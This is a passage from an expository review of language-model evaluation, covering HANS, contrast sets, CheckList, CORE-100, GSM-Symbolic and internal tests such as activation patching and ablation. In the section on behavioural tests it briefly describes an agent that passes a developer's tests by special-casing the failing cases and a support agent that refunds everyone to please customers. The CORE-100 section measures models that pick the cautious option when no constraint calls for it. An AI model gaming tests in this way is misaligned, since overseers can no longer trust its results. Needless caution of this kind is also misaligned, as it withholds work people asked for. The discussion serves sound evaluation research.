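BERT, the strongest of the four models, averaged about 55% on HANS, close to chance, but its errors were concentrated in the half made up of misleading items. A model that was guessing, or that found the sentences confusing, would have made mistakes on both halves. Within the misleading half, BERT was right on 39% of the items that joined two nouns with "and", but on none of those that swapped subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

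People found HANS harder than MNLI, but they didn't make the same errors as the models. Online workers averaged 76% and scored almost the same whether the rules gave the right answer or the wrong one. Three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues next added 30,000 new items with the same structure as HANS to the training data, about 8% of the size of MNLI. BERT's score rose to 100% in every part of HANS, and its score on the ordinary test barely changed. BERT had also done well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects, so its original failure probably came largely from training data that did not require that ability. DA, which ignores word order, still got only 26% of the misleading overlap items right, as one would expect.

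A perfect score on HANS did not mean that BERT had learned to reason about sentences in general. The researchers repeated the training without certain kinds of item. When they left out passives where the second sentence follows from the first, BERT's accuracy on those items fell from 100% to 0%. The training set still included many similar-looking passives where the second sentence does not follow, so BERT seems to have replaced one shortcut with another. The extra training did help on short comparisons from a separate dataset, raising accuracy from 28% to 73% where word overlap was misleading, but on long ones accuracy rose only from 26% to 33%.

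### Contrast sets and CheckList

HANS uses artificial sentences. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed starting from real test items instead. Experts make small changes to an item that usually reverse its answer, for instance by making a hostile film review favourable while keeping much of its wording. The original and its altered versions form a contrast set. Because the changes are small, any accidental clues in the original mostly remain, and a model that relies on them will tend to give the same answer as before.

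The researchers did this for ten datasets, usually spending one to three minutes on each new item. Model scores fell on all ten, from 93.8% to 84.2% accuracy on film reviews and from 79.9% to 54.2% F1 on DROP, a test of reasoning about numbers in a passage. To see whether the altered items were harder, the researchers took four of the tests themselves, each answering only items written by others. Their own scores fell by about one point or less on two datasets but by 6.8 points on Quoref, where the model had lost 15.1, so some of the model's drop on Quoref may reflect harder items.

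*Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) borrows the software-engineering practice of testing a program's parts separately. CheckList is a grid whose rows are abilities that most language tasks need, such as handling negation or names, and whose columns are three types of test. The failure rates below are for Google's commercial sentiment-analysis service in late 2019.

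| Type of test | What the tester does | Example | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes many simple items for one behaviour | "I didn't love the food" should be negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Makes a change that should not affect the answer | Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change that should move the answer one way, or at least not the other | Adding "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive | 34.6% |

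Invariance and directional tests don't need an answer key, so a company can run them on its customers' own messages, and faulty keys like those in GSM8K can't affect them. But they can be too easy to pass. A program that called every message neutral would pass every invariance test and the directional test in the table. It would fail the simple items about food, though, and Ribeiro and colleagues recommend using all three types of test where possible.

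### Why pairs need their own score

A model that always gives the same answer can also score well above zero on ordinary accuracy. Suppose a test has 100 pairs of yes-or-no questions, and the right answer is "yes" for one member of each pair and "no" for the other. A model that always says "yes" gets 50% of the questions right, but it scores zero if evaluators give credit only when both answers in a pair are right. A model that guesses at random also gets 50% of the questions right on average, but it gets both answers right in only 25% of pairs (0.5 × 0.5).

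| How the model answers | Score by item | Score by pair |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 50% | 0% |
| At random | 50% | 25% |
| Right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors | 90% | 81% |

The last row shows why a low pair score can be misleading. Occasional careless errors also lower the score, and they lower it more when a set has more than two members. It helps to compare the score with what unrelated errors would produce.

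Gardner and colleagues, for example, tested a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, on pairs of original and altered sentences. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the last two words describe the eating, but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" they describe the spaghetti. The parser correctly identified what such phrases described in 64.7% of original sentences and 46.0% of altered ones. If its errors had been unrelated, it would have got both right in about 30% of pairs (0.647 × 0.460). It got both right in 17.3%, which suggests that it often made the same choice regardless of the words in the phrase.

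### CORE-100 and the car wash

The same problem affects much newer models. In February 2026 a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most chatbots advised walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. A model that answers "drive" may have noticed this hidden constraint, or it may just favour driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that we can separate these explanations by asking about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card, for which walking is fine.

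Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday scenarios, each with a version where a hidden constraint applies and one where it doesn't. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" is enough to reverse the better choice, because a person can carry a lamp. The constraints fall into five families:

- Something must be present, like the car at the car wash.
- The means must be capable of the job.
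- A precondition must hold, so a car with a flat tyre is no use for driving.
- The business must offer the service.
- A step or time limit matters, for example because the shop is closed.

The two versions of a scenario differ in length by at most two words. Five people judged each version. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the answer to each version and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 passed. The researchers fixed these rules in advance, apart from a few logged changes such as lowering the standard for natural wording.

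In July 2026, ten models each had to choose between two labelled options, seven times per version. The last column counts a pair of versions as right if the model's most common answer was right for both.

| Model | Right when the constraint applied | Right when it did not | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% | 88% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 88% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 83% | 82% |
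| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 81% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 77% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 76% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 75% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% | 41% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gets a perfect score and ranks first on questions with a hidden constraint, the only kind that earlier tests used. It ranks fourth when versions without the constraint also count, because in 19 scenarios it usually answered as if the constraint were there. All ten models made this kind of error more often than they missed a real constraint.

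Li and colleagues' main measure is selectivity:

S = p(active) − p(removed)

Here p(active) is how often the model picks the cautious option, such as driving, when the constraint applies, and p(removed) is the same rate when the constraint doesn't apply. A perfect model has S = 1. A model that always picks the cautious option has S = 1 − 1 = 0, although it would score 100% on a test made only of hidden constraints. For GPT-5.4, p(active) is 0.916 and p(removed) is 0.306, so S is 0.61. Its accuracy over both versions is 80.5%, 11 points lower than on the constrained versions alone.

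The human raters had a selectivity of 0.867, which only DeepSeek V4 Pro exceeded, at 0.876. Comparing the models with the raters is unfair to the models, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios. The set is also small and in English, and the ten models did not include GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5, which were already available. The comparison between the two versions is much more reliable, because every model was tested on both.

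The models also still made the original car-wash mistake. Their average accuracy on constraints about presence was 73%, compared with 92% or more for each of the other four families. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, they answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. There were only 16 presence scenarios, and Li and colleagues call the breakdown by family exploratory.

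They also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models whose probabilities they could read. A model that fully applied the constraint would favour driving at every distance. Instead, each model's preference for walking weakened with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and the constraint only shifted the balance towards driving. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, but its preference for walking was weak even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away. It answered correctly without treating the constraint as decisive. These results are evidence about how the answer depends on the question, but they don't identify the computation inside the model.

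### When the instructions or format are to blame

Narrow tests often use strange inputs to distinguish between mechanisms that ordinary inputs can't tell apart. This makes them especially open to the objection that a model failed because of unclear instructions, an unfamiliar layout or a bad scoring rule.

The best reply is to add a control condition that makes the same incidental demands but leaves out the one of interest. In CORE-100, some prompts state the hidden fact, for example that the couch is too heavy to carry. As a control, others add an irrelevant clause of similar length, about the couch's grey cover. Irrelevant clauses changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points, while stating the fact raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points more than an irrelevant clause did. So Llama could often use the fact once it was stated, and its errors did not come from extra wording.

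Li and colleagues also tried instructing four models to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction produced a statistically reliable gain in selectivity, and it was small, at 0.04. Less obvious instructions might still work better.

Scoring needs the same care. When GPT-5.4 graded responses using a prompt that identified the constraint the scenario was about, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to versions without the constraint as wrong. When the prompt contained only the question, the correct answer and the response, GPT-5.4 made no errors in 480 cases.

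Results from other recent tests are less conclusive. *A2RBench* (2026), a set of automatically generated reasoning puzzles, includes versions with different symbols. When the symbols changed, GPT-5's score fell by 17.7 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 4.6. The paper takes the drop as a sign that the models rely on familiar symbols, but it could also reflect the extra work of keeping track of unfamiliar ones.

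In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual questions, such as counting regions in a picture. GPT-5.5, the highest-scoring model, got 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5% despite its strong results on reasoning and coding leaderboards. The human scores show that the questions are answerable and clearly worded, but the format may still suit people better than models, because models take in images differently. A gap of 85 points matters to anyone planning to use these models for such visual work, whatever its cause.

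### Shortcuts that nobody thought of

Gardner and colleagues concede that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". Failing one can show that a model does not follow the intended rule, but passing can't confirm that it does, because the model may be using a shortcut that the test's author didn't anticipate. This is a practical problem, since BERT had trouble with passives after it had mastered the rest of HANS.

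Evaluators can reduce it. Someone writing a contrast set only has to find natural ways to reverse the answer, and doesn't have to name a shortcut in advance. CheckList's grid prompts testers to consider abilities they might have overlooked, and in a user study, people who had it found almost three times as many faults as people who did not. Broad suites can also help. Several models got identical scores of 97.5% on one of HELM's tasks, which is a good reason to write a targeted test with pairs of research papers that belong under different labels. But even with these measures, a pass is not proof, and I think the objection succeeds against anyone who treats it as proof.

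### New items from old templates

Developers can train models on published tests, deliberately or by accident. Researchers usually respond by generating new items. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The reasoning steps stayed the same, so a model that can carry them out should do about equally well on every version.

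Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, and most did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Scores also varied from one set of 100 versions to another, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B. Changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names. In a separate test, adding a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer lowered scores by up to 65%. They suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically. However, GPT-4o and Llama3-8b hardly did worse on the new versions, which counts against such a general conclusion.

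Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-examined 20 of the models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. When they accounted for the grouping of the new items, 50 for each original question, only eight models showed a statistically significant change. Although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to avoid it, the new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which make arithmetic harder. Controlling for number size removed the significant result for half of the eight models. For five of the eight, the effect was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a short computer program.

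This seriously weakens the claim that changing names and numbers exposes a general lack of reasoning. But it doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected, because a real drop of a few points is hard to detect with 100 original questions. Długosz and colleagues also did not re-examine the result on irrelevant clauses, so their criticism doesn't apply to it.

These were all models from 2024 or earlier, and the evidence on later ones comes mostly from other tests. In A2RBench, GPT-5 scored 38.9% on the original puzzles and 39.0% on variants of them, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 39.8% and 41.0%, so variation alone did not lower their scores. But the original puzzles were new too, so the comparison doesn't show whether the models would have done better on puzzles they had memorized. Pennino et al. (2025), in *From Reasoning to Code*, used further training to raise a small coding model's score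 on a harder version of GSM-Symbolic from 29.8% to 67.3%.

New items also protect a test less if its templates are public. The 30,000 training items that brought BERT to 100% on HANS had the same structure as HANS items, but none came from HANS itself. A fair test therefore has to vary the structure as well as the names and numbers.

Evaluators can also adjust the difficulty of generated tests. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used tasks that are easy but tedious for people and made them longer or more complex until the leading models of the time failed. Scores at several difficulty levels are more informative than a single average because they show where a model begins to fail, but they don't establish why. The model may know the right procedure and lose its place after many steps, or it may be using a shortcut. To distinguish these explanations, an evaluator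 would need items of equal length on which they predict different answers.

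## The case for tests that look inside the model

A test built from controlled inputs catches a shortcut only if its designers include inputs on which the shortcut fails. Some researchers therefore want to examine the model's computation directly. They point out that two models can give the same answers by different computations, and when the inputs change, one may keep working while the other fails.

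A simple memory task shows how this can happen. The model reads a list of key-value pairs and then one of the keys again, as in "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", and has to give the value that went with that key, which here is 3. It can attach each key to its value while reading, so that the 3 already carries the information that it belongs to C, or it can do the matching only at the end, when the C comes up again. Both methods give 3, and a test that used only short lists would not show the difference between them. But *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that, in some kinds of model, the second method runs out of capacity sooner as lists grow.

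### How activation patching works

Arora and colleagues trained small models of several designs on this task and used activation patching to find out which method each had learned. A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes. For the memory task, it goes like this:

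1. Run the model on the intact list and save its activations.
2. Change the key that matters, so that "C 3" becomes, say, "K 3", and run the model again. It can no longer find the answer.
3. Run the changed list once more, but replace the activation at one chosen token with the saved one from the intact list.
4. See whether the right answer comes back. If it does, the activation at that token carried the missing information.

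The table gives the average probability of the right answer for the largest version of each of four designs, on lists of 32 pairs. The researchers patched the activations between the first layer and the second.

| Design | Intact list | Changed list | Patched at the key | Patched at the value | Patched at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
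| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

In the transformer, the design behind most language models, patching at the value fully restores the right answer, so the first layer has attached the key to its value. The same patch does nothing for Mamba, which recovers only when the researchers patch the final key, so its first layer has already done the matching there. The accuracy scores show only that Mamba does slightly worse than the transformer.

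This first description of Mamba was too simple. When Arora and colleagues patched activations within its layers, they found that a small component, which mixes each token with the few before it, carried the key forward. Mamba could not learn the task without this component. They concluded that Mamba does use a version of the transformer's method, but carries it out within one layer. The results of patching depend on how finely researchers divide up the model.

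### The text-to-SQL experiment

Habibi and colleagues turned patching into a pass-or-fail test. Their task was to translate English requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. To do this, a model needs the database's schema, which lists its tables and columns. In one example, the request is for the "url" from the "safekeeping copy", but the schema has a table called "backup" with a column called "website", so the right query is "SELECT website FROM backup". Every query in the dataset has this simple form, and the requests use synonyms of the real names to give the model a reason to consult the schema.

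The researchers started from a model with 33 million parameters trained only on short stories. They trained two copies of it on the SQL task. The only difference was that one copy's training requests always included the schema and the other's never did. They then tested each copy with and without schemas in the prompt. Exact match requires the whole query to be right, and field accuracy is the share of table and column names that are right.

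| Schemas in training | Schema in the test prompt | Exact match | Field accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| No | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |

The copy trained without schemas got 93.5% of the names right with no schema to read. It had presumably learned which column names tend to go with which requests. That would be of little use with a new database that uses different names, yet this copy scored almost as well on field accuracy as the copy that had schemas.

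For the internal test, Habibi and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair were the same except for one word in the schema, which was correct in the "clean" prompt and wrong in the "corrupted" one. For each prompt they took the model's raw scores (called logits, which the model converts into probabilities) for the right name and the wrong name, and subtracted the second from the first. The sensitivity to the schema is the change in this difference:

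Δ = difference(clean) − difference(corrupted)

Suppose the right name leads by 3.0 with the clean prompt and by 1.0 with the corrupted one. Then Δ is 2.0. If the model ignored the schema, Δ would be zero. A pair passes the test if it meets three rules:

- **Sensitivity.** Δ is at least 0.4.
- **Recovery.** Copying the clean activation of the schema word into the corrupted run, at some layer, restores at least 90% of Δ. In the example, the lead would have to rise from 1.0 to at least 2.8.
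- **Same layer.** The layer that most often achieves this across all the pairs also achieves it for this pair.

The third rule exists because a model with a reusable procedure for consulting schemas should run it in the same place each time. The test used 100 pairs, 20 in each of five categories. The copy trained with schemas had an average Δ of 1.88 and passed on 76% of the pairs, compared with 0.65 and 59% for the other copy.

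| Change to the schema word | Example | Passes, trained with schemas | Passes, trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, both words used as column names in training | price, cost | 55% | 25% |
| Synonym, neither used as a column name | mouse, rat | 80% | 45% |
| Unrelated, both used as column names | price, brand | 75% | 70% |
| Unrelated, neither used as a column name | mouse, car | 95% | 85% |
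| Unrelated, one of each | price, rat | 75% | 70% |

Habibi and colleagues conclude that the internal test separates real use of the schema from pattern-matching better than accuracy does, citing a gap of 17 points in pass rates but only about 5 in field accuracy.

### How well the conclusion holds up

The 59% is the most awkward figure because the researchers designed the test to detect a procedure for consulting schemas, and the model that scored it had never seen a schema in its SQL training. The model may have a general tendency to copy words from the prompt, which it could have picked up from the stories. Whatever the reason, an evaluator with no better model for comparison might well take 59% as a sign that this one partly understood schemas.

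The comparison with accuracy also depends on how accuracy is measured. The 17-point gap is larger than the 5.6-point gap in field accuracy but smaller than the 21.9-point gap in exact match. Exact match is stricter and closer to what a database user needs, since a query with one wrong name does not run properly. By that measure, ordinary testing had already separated the two models at least as well as the test that looks inside them.

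An evaluator could also have learned a lot by deleting the schema from the prompt, which requires no access to the model's internals. Without the schema, the schema-trained copy falls from 94.0% exact match to 0.0%, which shows that it depends on the schema. This control is a little crude, because a prompt with an empty space where the schema should be was also unfamiliar to that copy, and unfamiliar prompts can lower scores sharply on their own. The other copy fell from 72.1% to 10.4% when the researchers added a schema it did not need. A cleaner control would keep the format and change only the column name, to see whether the query changes with it. Habibi and colleagues' prompt pairs do this, and their first rule needs only the model's output scores.

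The second and third rules do use the internals, but they may be too easy to pass. The prompts in a pair differ by one word. Copying in the clean activation at that word before the first layer runs is equivalent to correcting the word in the prompt, which would restore all of Δ in any model. In the earliest layers, little information from the wrong word has reached the other tokens, so a patch there should still restore most of Δ. Since the second rule accepts whichever layer works best, many pairs that pass the first rule would probably pass the second for this reason alone.

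The evidence about layers fits that explanation. In the schema-trained copy, the first three layers together account for 89% of the passing pairs, which Habibi and colleagues take as a sign of a localized procedure. They contrast this with 34% for the other copy, but that figure covers only its single most common layer. Three layers with about 30% each would also add up to about 89%, so the two figures do not show that processing is more concentrated in one copy than in the other.

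*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes standards of evidence for claims about mechanisms, warns against this kind of procedure. Evaluators who search for a layer where an intervention works, and then report that it works there, will nearly always find something to report. They could avoid the problem by choosing the layer in advance, or by choosing it on half of the pairs and testing it on the rest.

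If we treat the two sets of results as separate, the 17-point gap has a standard error of about 6.5 points and a 95% interval from roughly 4 to 30, so the gap is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Each category has 20 pairs, so a difference of 75% to 70% is a single pair, and two of the five categories differ by only that much. Thirteen of the 17 extra passes come from the synonyms, where the models differed relatively little in average sensitivity.

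The sensitivity figures in the paper's text also differ from those in its table. The overall difference between the models is 1.23 in the text and 0.93 in the table. For pairs like "price" and "rat", it is 2.35 in the text and 0.77 in the table. The schema-trained copy is ahead in both versions, but readers should not rely on the category figures until the researchers explain the mismatch.

Patching can also help locate the schema's influence inside the model. It can show that this influence passes through the activation at one word, while a failure on the second or third rule would suggest that the model spreads the computation out or does it differently each time. That information could help an engineer repair the model, but changing the schema and looking at the query is enough to test whether the model uses the schema.

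### Using ablation to find out what benchmarks test

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, used internal evidence to examine benchmarks instead of models. To find out which abilities a model draws on in a test such as GSM8K, they used ablation, which means removing or zeroing part of a model to see what depends on it.

They first defined ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and long-term knowledge, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. To check these, they asked ten people with university degrees to say which ability each of a sample of questions required, and the answers matched the intended ability 92.2% of the time. They then ranked the model's parameters, also called weights, by their importance for each ability:

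importance = | gradient × weight |

The gradient is the rate at which the model's error on the questions changes as the weight changes. Multiplying it by the weight gives a rough estimate of how much the error would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight gets a low score if changing it barely affects the error or if it is already close to zero.

For each ability, Kim and colleagues set the top 1.024% of the weights to zero. They limited this to the MLP layers, which process each token separately, because zeroing weights throughout the model destroyed its ability to write coherently. In one word problem, a woman works eight hours a day and walks for five minutes in each hour, and the model has to work out how many minutes she walks in five days. The intact model answers 200. With MLP weights zeroed, it answers 12,000 in fluent sentences. With weights zeroed everywhere, it gets stuck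 repeating the same calculation.

Finally, they ran the original model and its ten damaged versions on ten benchmarks and computed an Ability Impact Score (AIS) for each ability and benchmark:

AIS = (original score − score after ablation) / (original score − chance score)

An AIS of 1 means the ablation reduced the model to guessing, and 0 means it made no difference. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 77.1% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%. Its AIS for inductive reasoning was 0.064, so the ablation lowered its score by about 3.6 points.

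Kim and colleagues report that most benchmarks draw on several abilities, and that benchmarks with similar labels draw on different ones. They also report that coding tests depend on a particularly wide range of abilities, and that in a few cases removing an ability seems to improve the score. The table compares the ability that each benchmark's name or purpose suggests with the one whose ablation lowered the Llama model's score most.

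| Benchmark | Expected ability | AIS | Ability with the highest AIS | AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | Long-term knowledge | 0.091 |
| LogiQA (logic) | Deductive reasoning | 0.019 | Temporal and commonsense reasoning (tied) | 0.033 |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense reasoning | 0.026 | Inductive reasoning | 0.064 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | Long-term knowledge | 0.086 | Spatial reasoning | 0.094 |

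These results may mean that the benchmarks have misleading names, as Kim and colleagues argue, or that the ablations didn't isolate the abilities. The first explanation seems doubtful because commonsense reasoning has the joint lowest AIS of all ten abilities on CommonsenseQA, and it is hard to see why answering factual questions should depend more on spatial reasoning than on knowledge. As for the second, all ten sets of questions were multiple-choice and came from the same language model, so some of the weights that ranked highly may simply help with questions of that kind.

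A control would help decide between these readings. Kim and colleagues could have zeroed the same number of weights at random, or weights important for something unrelated such as spelling, and then computed the AIS, but they report no such comparison. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, all ten ablations had an AIS between 0.09 and 0.13. The researchers infer that programming uses nearly every ability, but general damage would produce the same pattern.

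The finding that removing an ability can help is weaker still. Kim and colleagues describe gains of one to two percentage points, but the lowest AIS in their table is −0.0098, on LogiQA, where guessing gives 25%. That would be a gain of only 0.7 points even for a model with a perfect score. Other figures also conflict. The raw accuracies for NQ-Open in one table imply an AIS of 0.33 for contextual recall, but another table lists 0.09.

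The idea that benchmarks mix abilities is still plausible, and the three models Kim and colleagues tested had moderately similar profiles. The method also takes only a few hours of GPU time per model. But the individual scores are not yet a sound basis for relabelling a benchmark.

### Mechanistic unit tests

Ablation and patching show that changing a part of the model changes the answer. Many changes would do that. Cutting a random cable in a car may stop the radio, but so would removing the battery, and neither shows where the radio gets its signal. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* proposes a set of checks, called mechanistic unit tests, for whether an intervention is specific to the behaviour that it is supposed to explain. The name comes from software engineering, like the idea behind CheckList. There are four checks, illustrated here with the SQL task:

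- The effect should survive rewrites that don't matter. If patching the schema word works for "show me the prices", it should work for "list the prices".
- The effect should disappear on matched negatives, which look similar but don't call for the mechanism. A story that happens to contain the words "table" and "price" would be one.
- The intervention should do little damage elsewhere. A patch meant to change the column name shouldn't also change the table name or break the query.
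- The intervention should beat cheap alternatives of the same size, such as patching another word or zeroing an equal number of random weights.

The second and fourth checks are the ones that Habibi and colleagues' and Kim and colleagues' experiments most clearly lack.

A stronger intervention usually has a larger effect on the target and does more damage elsewhere. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* therefore plots these two effects against each other at several strengths and calls the resulting curve a specificity frontier. Suppose one ablation lowers a model's arithmetic score by 20 points and its reading score by 2, while another lowers arithmetic by 20 and reading by 18. An evaluator who measured only arithmetic would rate them equally, but the plot would show that the second ablation's effect is mostly general damage.

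The paper tries the checks in a controlled case study and a small pilot on distilgpt2, a compact version of GPT-2. In both, the effect on the target looked convincing by itself but hid failures, for instance when the text contained a negation. These results show that the problem occurs, but not how often in published work.

An earlier paper, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), compares proposed circuits with randomly drawn ones. A circuit is a set of connected parts thought to produce a behaviour together, and it counts as partly necessary if removing it usually does more harm than removing a random circuit. *What Would Falsify It?* adds that no single control covers everything. It found that interventions of equal nominal size could change the model's internal state by different amounts, so it recommends measuring the actual size of each change and using a separate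 control for each step in an argument.

### Whether the mechanism matters when the answers are right

An internal test, however specific, is worth the effort only if it matters how a model reaches its answers as well as whether they are right. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that it does. In one example, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". Spanish requires a gender, the English sentence doesn't give one, and the masculine is an acceptable default. But the model may have chosen it because it associates doctors with men. No single translation would reveal this, and a company that must not base decisions on such associations needs to know.

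Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, also think that outcomes are not enough, but they want to study the process through behaviour, arguing that "behavioral systems require behavioral tests". Their subject is agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. Suppose two agents are asked to fix a bug and both pass the developer's tests, but one wrote special code for the failing cases while the other repaired the underlying fault. An evaluator can tell them apart by reading their edits. Two customer-service agents may also both satisfy their customers, one by solving problems and the other by refunding everyone immediately. An evaluator could detect the second by varying the complaints.

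Cherep and colleagues define a behavioural test as one that must give different results for two agents that have the same outcome score but differ in a property such as robustness or strategy. A test can meet this definition without evidence from inside the model, as HANS already does with its controlled inputs.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cherep and colleagues call research on model internals complementary to their own approach. Their main reservation is that its findings are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold in other settings. Lee and colleagues accept that such findings must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive before anyone can use them for evaluation. They rate four common families of methods, and none clearly meets all three standards.

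Their translation example also shows why internal evidence can't replace well-designed inputs. Suppose that in the training text every doctor was a man and every man was a doctor, and researchers find a neuron that is active whenever the model writes "el doctor". The neuron could represent "doctor" or "male". Studying it further on the same sentences won't settle which, so the researchers still need controlled inputs, such as sentences about female doctors or male teachers.

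*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) takes the stricter view that a benchmark is not a valid test of a capability if a system without the right mechanism can pass it. That would rule out most benchmarks in use. Kalaitzidis also says it would count against this approach if ordinary benchmarks predicted behaviour in new conditions at least as well as criteria based on mechanisms. Experiments can make that comparison and so settle much of the dispute.

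The best evidence so far comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether a model's answer would be right after a change to the input that should not affect the answer. One task was to decide whether an item's price lay between two limits, and the change replaced the dollar sign with another currency's. Earlier research had identified the intermediate results the model computes for this task.

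Huang and colleagues located the activations that carry such a result and copied them from the new question into runs on familiar questions that the model had answered correctly. If the output of those runs then agreed with the model's answer to the new question, the model seemed to be using its normal method, so the researchers predicted that the answer was right.

They compared this with the usual approach of trusting answers that the model gives a high probability. Each method's score was the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the changed currency, the internal method scored 0.86 and the best version of the usual approach scored 0.63. In another task, the model had to work out who receives something in a sentence about two people. When the names came from another language, the scores were 1.00 and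 0.77. The internal method did best on eight of ten such changes.

It had no such advantage where researchers understood the mechanism poorly. On unaltered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the usual approach scored slightly higher, 0.81 to 0.79. Huang and colleagues suggest that questions about law and algebra share little except their format, so they have hardly any mechanism in common.

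These results came mainly from one eight-billion-parameter model, and the comparison was with probabilities and other readings of the activations, not with behavioural tests like those Cherep and colleagues propose. Still, they support part of Lee and colleagues' case. Knowing how a model gets its right answers can help predict when it will start getting wrong ones, at least for narrow tasks with a known mechanism. Someone choosing a model seems to have little reason to care about a mechanism that doesn't help predict future answers and that no rule forbids.

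*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the results of a finite set of behavioural tests can fit several accounts of what a model has learned, which gives safety researchers a further reason to use tests that look inside it.

### Access, algorithms and thresholds

Companies that sell access to a model over the internet generally provide neither its activations nor its weights, so their customers can't run these tests on the models they are most likely to buy. The developers can run them, and so can anyone who uses a model with downloadable weights.

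The evaluator also has to know what the right computation would look like, so Habibi and colleagues exclude open-ended writing. Nobody could write rules for the internal steps a model should take to produce a good letter of apology, for example.

Even a simple task may have several good algorithms. The transformer and Mamba both did well on the memory task, but a rule that the first layer must attach each key to its value would have failed Mamba, which gave the right answer a probability of 90%. Models of the same design can differ too. In two smaller versions of Mamba, with average probabilities of 74% and 79%, the matching took place in different layers. A fair internal test would have to accept every sound mechanism, including those its designers haven't thought of. Designers of narrow tests can likewise overlook shortcuts, but that leads them to pass bad models rather than fail good ones.

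How researchers describe a mechanism also depends on choices that the data can't settle. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) points out that the same mechanism can look concentrated in a few places or spread out, depending on the kind of unit researchers divide the model into. Averaging over many kinds of prompt may blend several mechanisms into a description that fits none of them. And steering a model's behaviour by changing an activation does not prove that the model normally uses that activation to produce the behaviour.

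The thresholds are also hard to justify, since nothing in the SQL task makes 0.4 the right minimum for sensitivity or 90% the right share to recover. Habibi and colleagues tried several other values, and the schema-trained copy stayed ahead by 10 to 20 points each time. The ranking of the two models is therefore fairly secure, but a pass rate of 76% has no clear meaning by itself. The researchers suggest calibrating thresholds on tasks where the true mechanism is known, which would also show how often a model without the mechanism passes. Results may also be unstable, since *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that small changes in the data or settings can produce very different circuits. The paper recommends that researchers routinely report how much their results vary.

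Finally, internal analysis is slow and expensive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, notes that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces a single token, and warns that such an explanation may capture only one of several pathways that contribute to the result. The experiments described here used models with at most eight billion parameters, on tasks with answers of a few words. An agent that repairs software may write many thousands of tokens and react to the results of its own commands, and researchers do not yet have a reliable way to summarize the computation behind behaviour of that length.

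## The case for ability profiles estimated from individual questions

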